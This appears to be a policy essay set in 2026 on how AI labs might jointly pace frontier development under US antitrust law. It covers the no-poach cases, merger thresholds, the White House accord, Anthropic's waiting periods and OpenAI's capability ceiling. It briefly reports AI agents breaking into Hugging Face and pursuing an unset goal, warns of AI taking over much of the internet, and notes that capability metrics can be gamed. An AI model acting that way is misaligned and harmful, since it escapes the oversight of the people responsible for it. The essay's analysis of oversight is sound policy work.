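Silicon Valley firms have tried before to avoid bidding for each other's staff. From about 2005, Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar made a series of secret agreements, mostly in pairs, not to approach each other's employees about jobs. Emails that came out in court show how the firms held each other to these agreements. In one, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told colleagues that Apple's Steve Jobs had warned him, "if you hire a single one of these people that means war".

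The Justice Department sued the six companies in September 2010 and settled with them the same day. They paid no fine but had to stop making such agreements for five years. Lucasfilm settled a similar case that December. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action. Three companies together paid $20 million, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe together paid $415 million in 2015, after a judge rejected a smaller offer as too low. The total comes to about $6,800 per employee before lawyers' fees.

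Matthew Gibson estimated what the agreements had cost in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021). He used salaries that employees had posted on the website Glassdoor, and compared the companies in the pacts with other technology firms. The investigation ended the agreements at a time the companies had not chosen, so a rise in their pay relative to the others afterwards suggests how far the pacts had held it down:

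effect = change in pay at the colluding firms − change in pay at the other firms.

After adjusting for differences between jobs and employers, Gibson found that the pacts reduced salaries by an average of 5.6 percent. Stock bonuses and job satisfaction were lower too. Someone who would otherwise have earned $120,000 lost about $6,700 a year, so the average settlement covered roughly one year of lost salary.

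A merger could reduce top researchers' pay by much more than the pacts did, as the earlier bidding example showed. The pacts stopped recruiters from contacting employees first, but employees could usually still apply for jobs, and hundreds of other firms could still make them offers. But only a handful of companies can give a leading AI researcher a frontier model to work on.

The pacts also did little to stop the companies competing in other ways. Google introduced its Android phone system in 2008 as a direct competitor to Apple's iPhone while the two companies' agreement was in force. Companies that stayed out of the pacts weakened them too. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, said in a court declaration that she had refused to limit Facebook's hiring from Google. In late 2010 Google gave all its staff a 10 percent raise, which the press attributed largely to employees leaving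 for Facebook. A limit on the pace of AI research would face the same difficulty if a strong lab refused to join.

### What antitrust law allows

US law makes the merger case and a private common rule hard to bring about. The Clayton Act bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The merger guidelines that federal agencies issued in 2023 measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. They presume harm if a merger raises the total by more than 100 points and takes it above 1,800. Three labs with 27 percent each, as in the OpenRouter example, start with

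3 × 27² = 2,187,

leaving aside the small firms in the rest of the market. If the three merged, their share would be 81 percent and the total 6,561. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, but they would be starting 44 times over the limit on the increase.

The Sherman Act covers agreements between firms that stay separate. Courts condemn some of these, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. They judge others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead lists restricting output, dividing markets and exchanging sensitive information among the main risks for labs that cooperate. An agreement to delay better models could look like a restriction on output.

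In 1969 the US government accused the four largest US carmakers and their trade association of agreeing to hold back equipment for reducing exhaust pollution. They settled without admitting it. The labs would be delaying a dangerous product, while the carmakers' agreement kept a safer one off the market, but the labs could not count on that difference as a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court replied that the law does not accept the claim that competition is itself harmful.

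Several kinds of cooperation are legally safer. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies share some safety information through a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. A federal law on joint research and standards requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. Companies that notify the government in advance also face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit. Gan suggests that competition authorities should distinguish standards for safety and research speed from agreements on price or output, but warns that an exemption could still do harm.

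Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may deter labs even from cooperation that a court would allow. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines for collaboration between competitors in 2024. Anthropic asked the government that year for guidance specific to AI safety, and Felstead proposes new legislation or safe harbours to provide it.

A company may slow down alone without breaking antitrust laws, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Labs may also lobby together for a law that limits all of them. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor some agreements by giving companies in approved voluntary programmes a defence against antitrust claims. OpenAI was free to make its charter promise, but carrying it out could conflict with antitrust laws, because two competitors would be agreeing that one of them should stop competing.

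### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem when he called for a slowdown in mid-September 2026, writing that some of the coordination between labs would be "legally challenging" without government support. Under his plan, each lab would first give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check training as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The agreements among labs and between governments described earlier would follow.

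Only the first step was binding, and it applied only to Anthropic. Amodei gave two reasons for acting then. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had set. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He asked labs to take longer over each advance but did not ask them to stop training.

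Altman supported the plan on X, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also responded favourably. Neither was committing to a specific limit, since no one had yet proposed a number. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down, and doubted that the industry should police itself. A limit that slows every lab equally keeps the leader in front. Amodei presented this as a merit, because it would let labs gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

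The same-day launches about ten days later did not strictly contradict the call because, as Nolan observed, they did not involve frontier models. But they show how much competition would remain under a limit on frontier research. By mid-November, both companies had also released better flagships, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The White House accord

The first joint commitment came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, for which it is President Trump's preferred term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

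Each company undertook to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord carries no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audits and sets no limit on the speed of development, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. It states only that making the checks law may make sense later. Amodei called it "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, which suggests that the White House and Anthropic had different ideas of what would come next.

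The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who meet to discuss audits can easily end up discussing release dates. The White House's involvement may make a federal lawsuit less likely, but a president's signature does not change the Sherman Act.

The accord interfered little with competition. On the same day, OpenAI introduced a range of products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant, and replaced GPT-6 Sol with a newer version. Altman did say OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

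### Waiting periods and capability limits

On 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a more specific plan. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a five-part law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader limit on the pace of frontier AI development. He again rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

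Anthropic also took two steps alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making later models more capable. It will also delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. Drawing partly on Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

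Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In his example, self-improving AI needs six more generations to become extremely powerful, so the waits add up to 84 days. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

Suppose each new model would make research 50 percent faster. In 14 days with the old model, the lab does work that would have taken 14 / 1.5 = 9.3 days with the new one, so it loses about 4.7 days.

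| Length of each wait | Time lost per generation | Time lost over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.7 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 180 days |

On these assumptions, even the proposed law would therefore delay progress by about four to six months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The delay would be longer if each model sped up research more. If each one made research three times as fast, six 90-day waits would delay progress by 360 days.

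The six-week delay is probably the more expensive step. Launching six weeks late could cost a model up to 29 percent of its lifetime revenue in a market that was not growing, by the earlier estimate from OpenRouter sales. The true cost is probably lower, and would be zero if Anthropic had lacked the chips to start sooner. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, perhaps because investors expected the limits to change little.

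OpenAI's plan would limit capability instead of time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise that limit in stages. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each stage.

The two plans would affect leaders and followers differently. If every lab waits 60 days, the leader keeps about the same lead. If every lab has to stop at the same level of ability, the leader stops first and the others catch up. Anthropic was ahead on public models and proposed the wait, while OpenAI was behind and proposed the ceiling. Each company may sincerely prefer its own plan, but each plan also suits the company that proposed it.

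An agreement to limit capability requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity.

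Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A lab at the limit could use reinforcement learning to teach its model to write software or run experiments without changing how well it predicts text. The rule would then push labs towards more of the kind of training that OpenAI had interrupted after the Hugging Face break-in.

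The table sets out what the commitments and proposals would require.

| Commitment or proposal | What a lab must do | Who has accepted it | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a safe project near AGI and assist it | OpenAI | Only near the end |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Give outsiders employee-like access | Anthropic | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up four layers of checks | Six companies | None |
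| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Keep a new model out of capability research for 14 days | Anthropic | Small |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Start pretraining the next model at least six weeks late | Anthropic | Once |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Wait 60 to 90 days, among other duties | No one yet | Moderate |
| OpenAI's proposed ceiling, November 2026 | Stay below a capability limit until safeguards are adequate | No one yet | Depends on the limit |

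Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps. Amodei hopes that a successful and careful company will lead its competitors to adopt better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argued that competitors then copy both the safety practices and the faster pace, which is a bad trade-off if the practices are inadequate. On that view, Anthropic would do less harm by setting its example from second place. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from there, but thinks it works less well.

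Someone would also have to check that no lab was secretly breaking any of these limits. Customers couldn't tell if a lab broke a 14-day ban on using a model inside the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could notice a breach at Anthropic. The accord requires the other signatories to have an outside auditor, but not to give that auditor the same access to unreleased models as employees have.
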